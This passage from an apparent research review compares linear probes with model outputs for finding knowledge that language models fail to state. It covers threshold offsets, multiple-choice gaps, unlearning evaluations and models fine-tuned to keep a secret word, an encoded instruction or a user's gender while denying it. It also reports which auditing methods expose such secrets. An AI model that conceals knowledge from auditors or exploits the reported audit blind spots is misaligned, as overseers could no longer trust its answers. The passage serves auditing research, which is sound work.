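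| | GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

Confident contradictions were rare on BoolQ and SciQ and frequent only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors and the models' answers were at chance. A model that labels nearly every statement true would score about 50% on CREAK and seem to contradict the probe on most false statements, even if it gave true statements higher probabilities of being true than false ones. Accuracy alone isn't enough to tell whether this happened, but Liu and colleagues thought a better prompt would probably change the CREAK results substantially. The BoolQ scores are weak evidence about knowledge either way, because about 62% of BoolQ's questions have the answer yes.

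The last column comes from a weighted average of the probabilities that the probe and the model give to each answer. Suppose the probe gives the right answer a probability of 0.45 and the model gives it 0.90. With equal weights, the average is 0.675, so the combination gets the question right even though the probe alone gets it wrong. On SciQ, combining them added 0.9 and 1.9 points to the probe's score. The model's answer must therefore draw on some information that the linear probe misses, because adding a degraded copy of what the probe reads shouldn't help.

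The probe also had an unfair advantage because it had been trained on labelled questions and the model had not. To correct for this, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-answer pairs and then asked it directly. The fine-tuned model beat the probe by 6.9% on SciQ and 4.0% on CREAK, while the probe stayed 1.7% ahead on BoolQ. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters and may add knowledge, so these results don't cleanly measure what the original model knew. But they show that a probe's lead over querying a model without fine-tuning can come from the labels.

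### Answers a probe ranks first and the model never gives

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether each method scored correct answers above incorrect ones, which is more demanding than one right-or-wrong verdict per question. For each question, they collected one greedy answer and 1,000 random samples from the model (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B or Gemma 2 9B), and added the correct answer from the dataset if it was missing. The probe had the highest average $K$ (the share of correct-incorrect pairs ranked correctly) for all 12 combinations of model and relation. Its lead averaged 40% and was smallest for Llama, because P(True), the score from asking the model whether an answer is correct, did well on that model.

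On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. In some of these cases, making up 9% of all questions, the probe still ranked the correct answer first. The share falls to 7.2% when counting only cases where the model also gave that answer a probability below 1%.

How useful this knowledge is in practice depends on whether the list of candidate answers is sure to include the correct one. Greedy answers were right 21.2% of the time. Picking the sampled answer with the highest probability raised this to 22.3%, and picking the one the probe scored highest raised it to 23.7%. When the correct answer was always on the list, the probe's top-scoring answer was right 32.0% of the time, so most of the improvement requires someone who already knows the answer to make sure it is included.

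A probe might also rank the added answers higher because of their form, since they are names from a database and the model generated all the others. A simple control would be to add a wrong name from the same database, such as the author of a different book, and count how often the probe ranks it first.

A model that fails to state a fact in 1,000 attempts might still be able to state it, because all 1,000 attempts used the same prompt and asked for a bare answer. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that reasoning before answering produced correct answers that were effectively unreachable without it, even over many attempts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) considers three possible explanations. Reasoning could make the attempts more varied, so that one succeeds by luck. It could let the model derive the fact from other facts. It could also help the model recall a fact it has stored. For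 example, a model asked where Oasis played their first gig might recall the Boardwalk club after writing about the band's early days in Manchester. Only the recall explanation requires the model to have stored the fact itself, so it predicts that reasoning will help only with facts that separate tests show to be stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* argues that recall is the main explanation.

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tried a smaller hint. When a model got a question wrong, they started its reply with the first token of the correct answer and let it continue. If the question asked for Australia's capital, for example, they might supply "Can" and let the model add "berra". Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers of at least two tokens. A random first token lowered accuracy. The hint fixed about two thirds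 of the errors in which the correct first token had been the model's second to fifth choice, but under a third of those in which it had ranked below the top thousand.

The first token of an answer can reveal much of it, since few capitals begin with "Can". Sok and colleagues therefore compared correct beginnings with wrong ones that were for the same type of answer and that the model had assigned equal probability. The models continued the correct beginnings more confidently, which suggests that they recognized some of them. However, trying different first characters without the answer key helped little, because the models preferred their own wrong beginnings. These results are evidence of the same gap between recognizing and producing an answer, but they come from outputs alone. Another output-based score may therefore detect some of the knowledge that seems hidden when one counts sampled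 answers.

That matters because hidden knowledge has to beat every such score, and Gekhman and colleagues tried only three.

### A good ranking and a bad threshold

Villuri and colleagues show how much information the logit margin, another output-based score, can recover. Their smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered YES whenever they asked whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises, but its logit margin had an AUC of 0.887 and a linear probe reached 0.964.

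With only YES and NO to choose from, the model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero. The useful quantity is then the *threshold offset*:

$$\text{offset}=\frac{\text{average margin}}{\text{standard deviation of the margins}}$$

Here it was 4.6, and every margin was positive. Villuri and colleagues replaced zero with a fitted threshold of about 2.93, again testing on logical structures left out of the fitting. This raised accuracy from 50% to 81.0%. No single threshold could have done much better with this ranking.

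The correction doesn't need labels for individual items. Using the median margin as the threshold also gave an accuracy of 81.0%, but it relies on knowing that half of the conclusions are valid. If 90% of the statements in a test were true, the same method would label nearly half of the true ones false, even with a perfect ranking. Estimating the offset from prompts with placeholder content gave an accuracy of only 55.9%.

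Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect as the fitted threshold. The offset fell from 4.64 to 0.01 and accuracy rose 32 points to 81.9%, but the AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893 on the 1,120 items used for this comparison. The margins suggest that the examples mostly stopped the model from answering YES to everything, rather than teaching it logic. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy further, to 90.2%, about the same as the probe's 89.8%, although the model may have worked out the answer while reasoning rather than revealed one already present.

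To see whether offsets matter more widely, Villuri and colleagues tested five models with three wordings, four pairs of answer labels and two orders of the options. In the 90 combinations whose labels were meaningful words, accuracy fell steadily as the offset moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93) and was at chance beyond about two standard deviations. The AUC varied much less. Two prompts can therefore give very different accuracies even when the model ranks the items equally well under both, which is a failure of measurement invariance. A threshold fitted for one wording also worked less well for another, with accuracies of 63% to 75% when the offsets differed by about two standard deviations.

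The other 30 combinations used arbitrary symbols, such as "B" for a supported conclusion and "A" for an unsupported one. With one order of the options, the 4-billion-parameter model had a margin AUC of 0.03, meaning it separated the two kinds of conclusion almost perfectly but swapped their letters. Moving the threshold can't fix that, though reversing the sign of the margin would raise the AUC to 0.97.

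This result is relevant to Gekhman and colleagues' P(True) scores, which also relied on the letters A and B. The models can't have reversed the letters on every question, because P(True) was the study's best output-based score. But if they confused the letters on some questions, the score would understate what the outputs contain. Repeating the test with the words "correct" and "incorrect" would take little effort.

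A model can have a large offset without having learned to conceal anything. Villuri and colleagues found an offset of 2.6 standard deviations in the 0.6-billion-parameter model before it had any training in following instructions or pleasing users. The 4-billion-parameter model had almost none at the same stage.

### Miscalibration, concealment and absence

When a model's replies are uninformative, comparing the margin with a probe helps to find out why. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

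| Regime | Margin AUC | Probe AUC | What should recover the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | high | high | a different threshold |
| Concealment | about 0.5 | high | access to internal states |
| Absence | low | about equally low | nothing |

They expect that changing the prompt won't help in cases of concealment, which seems too strong. The margin in the table was measured with one prompt, so a margin AUC of 0.5 shows only that the information is missing from one output under that prompt. Another prompt makes the model compute new internal states, from which it may well produce the answer.

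Real cases can also fall between the regimes. In the logic task, the smallest model was mainly miscalibrated but also had some information that the margin missed:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free-text replies | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Margin AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

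The probe's lead over the margin shrinks from 0.076 to 0.008 as the models get larger. Part of the remaining lead may come from the probe's training. The margin is itself a weighted sum of the numbers in the last layer's state, but its weights are fixed by the model, while the probe's weights and layer can be chosen using labelled examples.

The 4-billion-parameter model got 82 of the 1,200 items wrong, and the probe got 52 of those right. The probe was 95.0% accurate overall, so it made about 60 errors. Thirty of these were on items the model also got wrong, which leaves about 30 on items the model got right. This is the heterogeneity that Liu and colleagues described. An auditor who replaced the model's answers with the probe's would correct 52 errors and introduce about 30.

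A probe can also succeed here without using logic, because some invalid conclusions sound implausible. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still reached an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises. For conclusions made false by swapping who did what to whom, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so the premises clearly mattered there.

Villuri and colleagues designed a maze task to rule out plausibility as a cue. An ant starts at the origin and makes several moves, such as three units left and two units up, and the model has to judge whether a proposed final position is correct. Each wrong position is the true endpoint of another route, so the position alone doesn't reveal whether it is correct. A probe given only the position had an AUC of exactly 0.500. On routes of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the full probe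 0.581. They classify this as absence, a reassuring sign that their method doesn't report hidden knowledge everywhere. However, the result only rules out an answer that a linear probe could decode at the tokens they tested.

On routes of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The margin was less than half as far above chance as the probe. The signal missing from the outputs is therefore not always small, even in their own experiments.

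The results were different when the models wrote conclusions instead of judging them. Ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it looked complete, predicted correctness better than a probe did. For the 4-billion-parameter model under strict marking, the features had an AUC of 0.947 and the probe had 0.818. These models often failed by writing fragments, which anyone can spot without access to internal states. Marking by keyword overlap made this problem worse, because the marks then depended partly on the same visible features. A probe trained on such marks appeared to detect correctness even on new types of problem.

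### Whether a threshold can explain hidden facts

Villuri and colleagues conclude that the output logits already contain most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge. Their conclusion is convincing for studies that compare a probe with a model's accuracy. But a threshold offset can't explain the 40% gap that Gekhman and colleagues reported, because shifting all the scores for a question by the same amount leaves $K$ unchanged.

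In the two studies' rankings, the probe's lead is much smaller on Villuri and colleagues' logic task than on Gekhman and colleagues' factual questions. The logic task's prompt contains everything the model needs, while the factual questions require it to recall an author or a record label. A model may have more trouble getting recalled information into its output than information from the prompt. It is also possible that better prompts would shrink the factual gap, since only the probe had labelled questions to learn from.

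Neither study settles this. Villuri and colleagues used synthetic tasks in English and models of at most 8 billion parameters, and they didn't intervene on the internal states. The largest model Gekhman and colleagues tested had 9 billion parameters. Running P(True) with several wordings and worked examples, and using a few hundred labelled questions to choose among them, would show how much of the 40% gap remains.

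### The gap in multiple-choice tests

Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, compared probes with models' answers on 11 sets of questions. For each set, they trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The table gives two models' accuracy on six of the sets and how many points higher the first probe scored.

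| Questions | Qwen 2.5 7B | Probe's gain | Llama 3.1 8B | Probe's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.9% | 0.0 | 85.0% | +0.2 |
| MMLU, science and engineering | 65.2% | +0.2 | 54.7% | +0.2 |
| MMLU, humanities | 59.9% | +2.6 | 58.6% | +3.4 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 47.8% | +2.5 | 32.6% | +4.1 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 58.8% | +21.3 | 56.7% | +19.6 |
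| BBQ (age stereotypes) | 83.2% | +9.3 | 59.9% | +29.3 |

The probe gained the most on misconceptions and stereotypes, and almost nothing on the science questions, which are closest to ordinary factual knowledge. In about half of the BBQ questions, the correct option is that the text doesn't provide enough information. Llama chose that option in only 13% to 27% of cases on the two BBQ sets, while the probes chose it in 38% to 51%. Park and colleagues suggest that models override what they know because they prefer to give a definite answer. But a probe trained on BBQ's labels can also learn that the noncommittal option is often right, and one trained on TruthfulQA can learn what a truthful answer to a trick question tends to look like. Many of the probes worked poorly on other sets, so they probably learned much that was specific to the test they were trained on.

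Park and colleagues also changed the model's internal states so that the probe predicting its choice would give the same scores as the probe predicting the correct option. On TruthfulQA, this raised Llama's accuracy from 56.7% to 73.5%, close to the 76.3% achieved by the probe predicting the correct option. This shows that the altered part of the state influences the answer. But the changes were based on a probe trained on the answer key, so the improvement doesn't show that the model could have used the information by itself.

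The arithmetic results suggest trying a different answer format before turning to internal states. Qwen got 47.8% right when it had to choose an option, and the probe added 2.5 points. It got 91.6% of such problems right when it answered in free text, where it could write out its working.

### When the probe has more to go on

Some large gaps arise because the probe has information that the prompt doesn't provide. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recognize parallel phrases in Augustine's Latin sermons, such as "health might be wounded, life might die". The task was to take one phrase and rank its true counterparts above other passages from the same sermon. They scored the rankings by mean average precision, which is 1 if all the counterparts come first. A probe on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.93, while the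 same model scored 0.18 when asked directly.

But parallel phrases usually stand close together, and ranking passages by distance alone scored 0.984. The probe used the model's states from reading the whole sermon, and those states can contain information about position. The prompt listed 20 candidates in random order to remove that clue. The comparison therefore can't show that Llama had recognized the parallels and failed to report them. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 0.90 with the shuffled lists, so the task can be done without that clue.

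In a second task, on stories that illustrate the same proverb, probing and prompting both scored about 0.35 on small Llama models. McGovern and colleagues take this agreement as support for probing, but the two methods may agree because neither detects anything. When asked directly, the 1-billion-parameter model put only 49% of pairs in the right order, which is no better than guessing.

Labelled examples can create a similar imbalance. Choo and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B four examples and asked it what different user requests would require. It got 68.0% right, compared with 94.0% for their probe and 86.0% for their best text-only classifier. A classifier trained on the labels can therefore make up 18 of the 26 points between the prompt and the probe without using the model's internal states. The other 8 are better evidence that those states contain something extra.

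Sometimes a probe's score and a model's accuracy aren't on the same scale. *LUMOS* tested OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, on facts about entities that appear in the data exactly once. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 54% of the four-option questions correctly, while the probe's score was 84%. *LUMOS* interprets this gap as knowledge the model can't express, but also warns that the absolute values of its measures aren't comparable. A similar gap appears on questions about later events, which the model can't have seen. Accuracy on those was about 33%, and the probe's score was 61% to 64%. Both measures are roughly 20 points higher for the rare facts than for the unseen ones, so the 30-point gap between them may come more from how they are measured than from what the model knows. This subtraction is crude, because the unseen questions cover different topics and *LUMOS*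 kept only those that the models failed in open form.

One recent gap remained after more of these checks. In *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) had models predict from text how strongly audiobook narrators stress each word, on a three-level scale. A probe on Qwen3.8 27B got 66.7% right. When asked directly, the model got 58.6% without examples and 62.0% with 500, and recalibrating its answers didn't close the gap. A probe on the input vectors, which identify each word but not its context, got 62.9%, so the first probe must have used some context. For words that are stressed in some sentences but not others, the first probe also distinguished stressed from unstressed uses better than the model's answers did.

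Even this comparison isn't quite fair, since the probe was trained on over 100,000 sentences. The labels also come from cut-offs on a score that software computed from the recordings, and this convention is hard to convey in a prompt. And the task isn't factual recall. But a gap of a few points that remains after recalibration and 500 examples is more credible evidence of concealment than a 75-point gap that a measure of distance can reproduce.

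### An order for the tests

The explanations that are easiest to check should come first. Here is how the diagnosis could go for a set of true and false statements about capital cities, with separate countries for fitting and testing.

1. Read the replies. Count wrong answers separately from refusals and replies that contain no answer. If many are missing, restrict the model to two options before drawing any conclusion about knowledge. For open questions, also let it reason first.
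2. Compute the AUC of the margin. If it is high while accuracy is near chance, the model can rank the statements and the threshold is the likely problem. If it is far below 0.5, the model has probably mixed up the labels, so replace letters with words. For open questions, compute $K$ from answer probabilities and P(True) instead.
3. Correct the margin by fitting one threshold on the first group of countries and measuring accuracy on the second. This can't change the AUC, so it reveals how much of the failure was due to the threshold alone. Repeat it for each wording, as the offset varies between prompts.
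4. Optimize the prompt on the facts that will also train the probe, with the controls for leaked answers. The search should select prompts by AUC or $K$. If it selects by accuracy, it may do no more than move the threshold, as the four worked examples mostly did.
5. Train the probe and compare its AUC with the best one from the outputs. Give a text-only classifier the same items, and check that the probe has no clue, such as position, that the prompt lacks. To find out how certain the difference is, resample whole countries rather than single statements, because statements about the same country aren't independent.

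Suppose a model calls all 400 test statements true and so scores 50%. Its margin has an AUC of 0.80, and fitting a threshold raises accuracy to 72%. The best optimized prompt reaches an AUC of 0.88, the probe 0.90 and a text-only classifier 0.62. The outputs therefore contain nearly all of what the model knows about capitals, and the remaining gap of 0.02 may disappear with a different sample of countries. Someone who compared only the replies with the probe would wrongly conclude that the model conceals most of this knowledge. If the optimized prompt had stayed at 0.80, the case for concealment would be stronger, provided that the same search had worked on other facts the model was known to have.

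## Testing the methods on models with planted or removed knowledge

When a probe and an optimized prompt disagree about whether a model knows that Canberra is Australia's capital, repeating the measurements won't show which one is right. Checking an atlas won't either, because that confirms the fact without showing whether the model has learned it. To test an elicitation method, researchers need a model whose knowledge they have established without relying on that method's score, just as people check a thermometer in melting ice because they already know its temperature.

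Testing a method on a copy of the model with random weights can only reveal false alarms. Researchers can learn more by planting or removing knowledge. If they train a secret into a model, a method that doesn't find it has missed something the model knows. They can also remove or change a fact that the model used to know. If a method still finds the original fact, either some of it remains or the method is producing a false alarm. Removal gives less certainty than planting, because the researchers know what the training was meant to do but not whether it worked.

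### Training a secret into a model

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models in three settings to use a piece of information while denying they had it.

In the secret-word setting, the model is Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned on 300 conversations in which the assistant gives hints about a word, such as "gold", and the user tries to guess it. Another 150 examples trained the model to refuse to name the word. The word never appears in the training data, so the model has to infer it from the hints.

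In the encoded-instruction setting, Llama 3.3 70B receives an ordinary question and an instruction in Base64, a standard encoding of text as letters and digits. For example, it may answer a question about smartphones in the style of a telegram, but it won't reveal that the instruction told it to. It learned this from about 43,000 examples of following such instructions and 5,000 of keeping them secret.

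In the gender setting, Gemma learned from 500 conversations to answer as if every user were female or, in another version, male. It also learned to reply that it couldn't tell a user's gender.

Before comparing elicitation methods, Cywiński and colleagues checked that the models had learned their secrets. They gave the gender models 400 two-option questions whose answers depend on the user's gender, such as how much iron the user needs each day. These models did about as well as an ordinary Gemma that had the user's gender in its prompt, while Gemma without that information was near chance. This shows that the models use the information whether or not they ever state it, which is the independent evidence that tests of elicitation methods need.

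A smaller language model then served as the auditor. It received a prompt, the secret-keeping model's reply, the output of one elicitation method and the type of secret to look for. It could make one guess at the word or the gender, and five at the encoded instruction. GPT-4 scored the best of the five from 0 to 100 for similarity in meaning to the real instruction.

Four of the methods use internal states. The *logit lens* applies the model's final readout to a middle layer and lists the highest-scoring tokens. A related method lists the tokens whose vectors are most similar to the internal state. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separately trained network that breaks a state into a few active features out of many thousands. The auditor received either descriptions of these features or tokens related to them. The last method adds random noise to the states and collects the resulting replies.

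The output-based methods include writing the start of the model's reply, having the model write the user's next message, showing it many dialogues in which an assistant reveals secrets, and sampling more randomly. The table gives the auditor's percentage scores for ordinary requests, such as asking for a hint, and for direct demands to reveal the secret.

| Information added to the reply | Word, ordinary | Word, direct | Instruction, ordinary | Instruction, direct | Gender, ordinary | Gender, direct |
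|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1 | 1.1 | 23.7 | 13.4 | 51.8 | 50.5 |
| Logit lens | 84.0 | 4.1 | 18.5 | 21.4 | 68.2 | 66.2 |
| Most similar tokens | 85.1 | 2.8 | 48.8 | 52.2 | 55.7 | 57.9 |
| Autoencoder, descriptions | 62.4 | 1.4 | 19.9 | 26.3 | 85.4 | 87.0 |
| Autoencoder, tokens | 84.7 | 2.9 | 35.0 | 42.5 | 57.6 | 60.7 |
| Noise in the states | – | 1.4 | – | 16.8 | – | 57.1 |
| More random sampling | – | 1.6 | – | 23.0 | – | 59.8 |
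| Many example dialogues | – | 1.5 | – | 18.0 | – | 56.1 |
| Reply begun for the model | – | 4.3 | – | 95.9 | – | 95.5 |
| Model writes the user's message | – | 7.2 | – | 96.8 | – | 97.7 |

For the instruction and the gender, two output-based methods scored above 95%, well ahead of every method that used internal states. By the logic of Gekhman and colleagues' definition, the knowledge these models withhold doesn't count as hidden, because outputs reveal it at least as well as internal states do.

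For the secret word, by contrast, the logit lens raised the auditor's success rate from 42.1% to 84.0% when the prompts asked for hints. When the prompts demanded the word itself, the same method on the same models reached only 4.1%. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse such a demand without computing the word, so its internal states usually don't contain it. If an internal method finds nothing while a model is refusing, that is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

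The output-based methods did almost as badly on the word, although the models had clearly learned it. Training had strongly suppressed the English word, and the success rate rose notably when the models could give the word in another language.

No internal method was best for every kind of secret. Feature descriptions worked best for gender and poorly for the instruction, while the reverse was true of the most similar tokens. An auditor who didn't know what kind of secret to expect would have had trouble choosing between them.

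Cywiński and colleagues also gave the auditor the same kinds of information from the original models, which had no secrets. For the secret word, the auditor's success rate fell from 42.1% to between 8.9% and 29.9%, because the irrelevant tokens misled it. For gender, it stayed near or below 50%. The improvements in the table therefore come from the planted secrets rather than from extra information in general. In one small exception, the original Llama's most similar tokens raised the score for the instruction from 23.7 to 27.4, because that model could already decode some Base64.

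Cywiński and colleagues caution that these models are simple. A person might uncover the secrets in an ordinary conversation of several turns, so it is hard to show that special methods are needed. Each secret also came from a single round of fine-tuning. Secrets that arise during longer training may be spread more widely through a model and be harder to find.

Planting a secret can also make a method look more effective than it is. For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained Gemma models without mixing in unrelated conversations. This biased the models' internal states toward the secret word and made internal methods unrealistically effective at finding it. For the final version, they added ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related material.

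### Reading a secret without a trained reader

Some methods train a second language model, called an *activation oracle*, to answer questions about another model's internal states. When an oracle names a secret the other model is keeping, it is unclear how much of the answer came from those states and how much from the oracle's own training. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) compared such an oracle with a plain search. They ran Gemma 2 9B on about 3,900 ordinary documents and stored 26 million internal states, each with the text around it. Given a state from a secret-keeping model, their program finds the most similar stored states, and GPT-4o-mini names the theme of their texts.

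They tested this on 20 of Cywiński and colleagues' secret-word models, counting closely related guesses, such as "music" for "song", as correct. The search got 73%, the oracle 80% and a sparse autoencoder 51%. On gender, the scores were 94%, 91% and 72%. For the gender test, the program wrote 25 contrasting sentences and used the difference between their average states as a direction, much like a linear probe trained without labelled users. It then applied this direction to the difference between the fine-tuned model's states and the original model's. This requires access to the original model, which an outside auditor may not have.

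The 73% is good evidence that the secret word is in the states, since nobody trained the search to find secrets. It also suggests that this kind of secret is fairly easy to read. While a model gives hints about gold, its states apparently resemble those Gemma computes when reading about gold. All of these word tests used requests for hints, and the search might well do as badly as the logit lens when the model refuses.

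### Removing or changing a fact

The ideal reference for a model with removed knowledge is one that never saw the fact but was otherwise trained the same way. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, made such references for image classifiers by training ten networks from scratch without the pictures of one class. Several networks that had unlearned the class had 0% accuracy on its pictures, the same as a network that had never seen it. But the unlearned networks' internal states scored between 0.02 and 0.63 for similarity to those of the ten references, on a scale from 0 to 1, while another network trained without the class averaged 0.80.

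A low similarity score doesn't necessarily mean that knowledge remains. The original network, which had unlearned nothing, scored 0.58, while one unlearned network scored only 0.09, which looks more like scrambled states than preserved knowledge. Yong and colleagues' finding that the mismatched networks could relearn the class faster is stronger evidence that knowledge remains.

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) explains that retraining a modern language model from scratch for each removed fact would cost too much, so evaluations have to use substitutes. One substitute is to apply several elicitation methods to the same altered facts. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) did this with facts about which athletes play football, baseball or basketball. They trained three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to name one of the other two sports for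 16 or 64 athletes.

They made several versions of this edit, which differed in the parts of the model that the training could change. *Output-tracing* edits changed the parts with the most effect on the answer. *Fact-lookup* edits changed only the early layers in which the athlete's sport becomes readable to a linear probe. With the wording used in training, nearly all the versions named the new sport almost every time. Other methods gave very different results:

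| Method | After output-tracing edits | After fact-lookup edits |
|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt, optimized on half the athletes and tested on the rest | Little better than chance on average, but over 60% on Gemma 2 | Little better than chance on average, and under 40% on Gemma 2 |
| Linear probe, trained on athletes whose facts had not changed | Almost 100% in early layers | Lowest of all versions |
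| Retraining on the true sports of half the athletes, tested on the rest | Up to 63% | About 20% |

Each percentage is the share of altered athletes for whom the method recovered the original sport. Random guessing among three sports would be correct for a third of them.

For most models, an auditor using soft prompts would have concluded that the output-tracing edits had removed the facts, while one using probes would have concluded that the facts were intact. The probe's accuracy can't have come from the athletes' names alone, because it was much lower on the same names after the fact-lookup edits. Guo and colleagues plausibly suggest that output-tracing edits mainly changed the later machinery that turns a stored sport into an answer, so the sport remained decodable but the model no longer used it. Retraining could partly repair that machinery, whereas a soft prompt doesn't change the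 model's parameters.

Guo and colleagues used probes to choose which layers to edit, so the probe results somewhat favour the fact-lookup edits. But the retraining results also favoured these edits, and they did not use retraining to choose the layers.

Ordinary changes to the question format revealed some of the same differences. In a related experiment, Guo and colleagues tried to remove the sport of every basketball player from a model. One output-tracing version never gave the answer "basketball" when questions used the wording from its training, but it selected basketball 76.7% of the time in multiple-choice questions. The fact-lookup version selected it only 11.0% of the time in that format.

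### Retraining as an elicitation method

Unlearning may have taught the model a general habit of not giving a certain type of answer. If so, retraining it to give some of those answers could reverse the habit and bring back the rest. Retraining measures knowledge only if the facts used for it don't make the test facts easier to guess. Guo and colleagues ran into this problem when they changed every basketball player's sport to golf. Retraining on half the players restored the answers for all the others, because the model could learn that these people play basketball.

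Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built their test around this requirement. They collected facts such as the years of twentieth-century events. Learning when the World Health Organization was founded is no help in dating an unrelated treaty. After applying an unlearning method to all the facts, they retrained the model on 628 of them and tested it on 157 others, using multiple-choice questions. They measured success by

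$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

with both accuracies taken on the facts left out of retraining. For knowledge from Llama 3 8B's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods they tried, as long as the unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other knowledge.

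The recovery rate includes lucky guesses. Suppose the original model gets 75% of four-option questions right and the unlearned model gets 66% after retraining. The recovery rate is 66/75, or 88%. If we first subtract the 25% expected from guessing from both scores, it is 41/50, or 82%.

Deeb and Roger also tested retraining in a setting where they knew whether the model had learned the facts, using random birth years for invented people. A Llama model that had never seen these birth years got at most 31.2% right after retraining on some of them. That score is slightly above chance, and choosing the best of several training runs probably inflated it.

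They then made a model that had the knowledge but didn't show it. They taught Llama the birth years by changing only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. Then they applied unlearning to only the second half, which reduced the model's accuracy to 35%. The first half hadn't changed since the model learned the birth years, so the knowledge was still there. Retraining on some of the birth years raised accuracy on the others to 83%. Retraining thus gave a low score when the knowledge was absent and a high one when it was present but suppressed, a check that few elicitation methods have passed.

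The invented birth years also complicate the main result. When Deeb and Roger taught them to Llama in the normal way and then applied unlearning, the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods. A model that has never seen the birth years can score 31.2%, and the rate's denominator can't exceed 100%, so even complete removal could produce a rate of 31% or more. Those two methods therefore seem to have removed nearly everything. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. This makes validation harder, because researchers can be most certain of the ground truth for facts they planted themselves. But those facts may be much easier to remove than facts from a model's original training, which are usually the ones developers want to remove.

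If retraining fails to recover knowledge, that doesn't prove the knowledge was removed either. Deeb and Roger point out that if a model hid each fact in a different place, exposing some of the facts might do nothing for the others. On a set of general facts, Guo and colleagues' retraining never recovered more than 7%, whichever parts of the model they had edited, and they concluded that the test was too weak for that set.

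Retraining may also share a weakness with linear probes. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, studied 70 relations in eleven models. They found that fine-tuning on a new relation generalized much better when the original relation behind it was linearly readable in the model's states. Some facts that the models could recall did not support this generalization at all. The experiments did not involve unlearning, but if the same pattern holds after unlearning, a fact that a linear probe can't read is also less likely to come back through retraining. Negative results from both methods would then be weaker evidence that the fact is gone than they appear.

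### When the test teaches the model

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) make the most direct challenge to the pessimistic results about unlearning. They argue that some tests put the missing knowledge back into the model and then count it as retained.

Feng and colleagues demonstrated this with TOFU, a widely used set of questions about 200 fictitious authors. Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, was released before TOFU, so it can't have learned anything about these people. When they fine-tuned it on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions from the set, its accuracy on the remaining questions still improved significantly. They attribute this to accidental regularities in the questions, which a model can learn from some of the authors and apply to others. An evaluator who retrained an unlearned model on the same questions would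 see a similar rise and might mistake it for recovered knowledge. Deeb and Roger's birth years have little of this problem, but the only way to check each set of facts is to retrain a model that has never seen them.

Feng and colleagues similarly argued that an optimized prompt from earlier work could have been long enough to encode the answers. That prompt, 100 tokens long, had raised an unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 55% on about 1,300 four-option questions. Specifying one of four answers takes 2 bits, so the correct answers amount to about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55, or 1,430 bits. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each token can carry about 15 bits, and the whole prompt about 1,500.

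This calculation shows only that there was room for the answers. The search had used fewer than ten questions, whose answers contain at most 18 bits, so those alone can't have supplied the answers to all the other questions.

Their experiment is more persuasive. They trained a copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the test questions until it overfitted to them, then optimized a prompt on that copy using seven questions. When they gave the prompt to the ordinary Llama, its accuracy on the whole test rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The ordinary model's parameters hadn't changed, so the prompt must have caused the improvement. However, the prompt may have helped Llama handle the multiple-choice format instead of giving it any answers. Optimizing another prompt on the ordinary model with the same seven questions would help distinguish these explanations.

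Tests can also underestimate how much knowledge remains after unlearning. Feng and colleagues found that retraining usually needed fewer examples to recover the knowledge when the examples had the same format as the unlearning data, such as multiple-choice questions or running text. An outside evaluator who doesn't know which format the developer used may choose a different one and miss some of the remaining knowledge. Feng and colleagues recommend that tests add as little information to the model as possible and cover the tasks people will use it for.

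The first recommendation matters for recent prompt-based evaluations such as *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) and *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026). Both found that prompting could still draw supposedly removed facts from models that did well on standard tests. However, a search that uses the correct answers, as in *REBEL*, may supply some of those answers itself.

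### Four possible outcomes

An optimized prompt and a probe can each succeed or fail on the same fact. For each combination, the table lists the remaining possible explanations and gives an example from a model whose knowledge researchers had altered. The examples with planted secrets replace the prompt and the probe with methods from Cywiński and colleagues, who had tuned both kinds of method on separate validation data.

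| Prompt | Probe | Explanations that remain open | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
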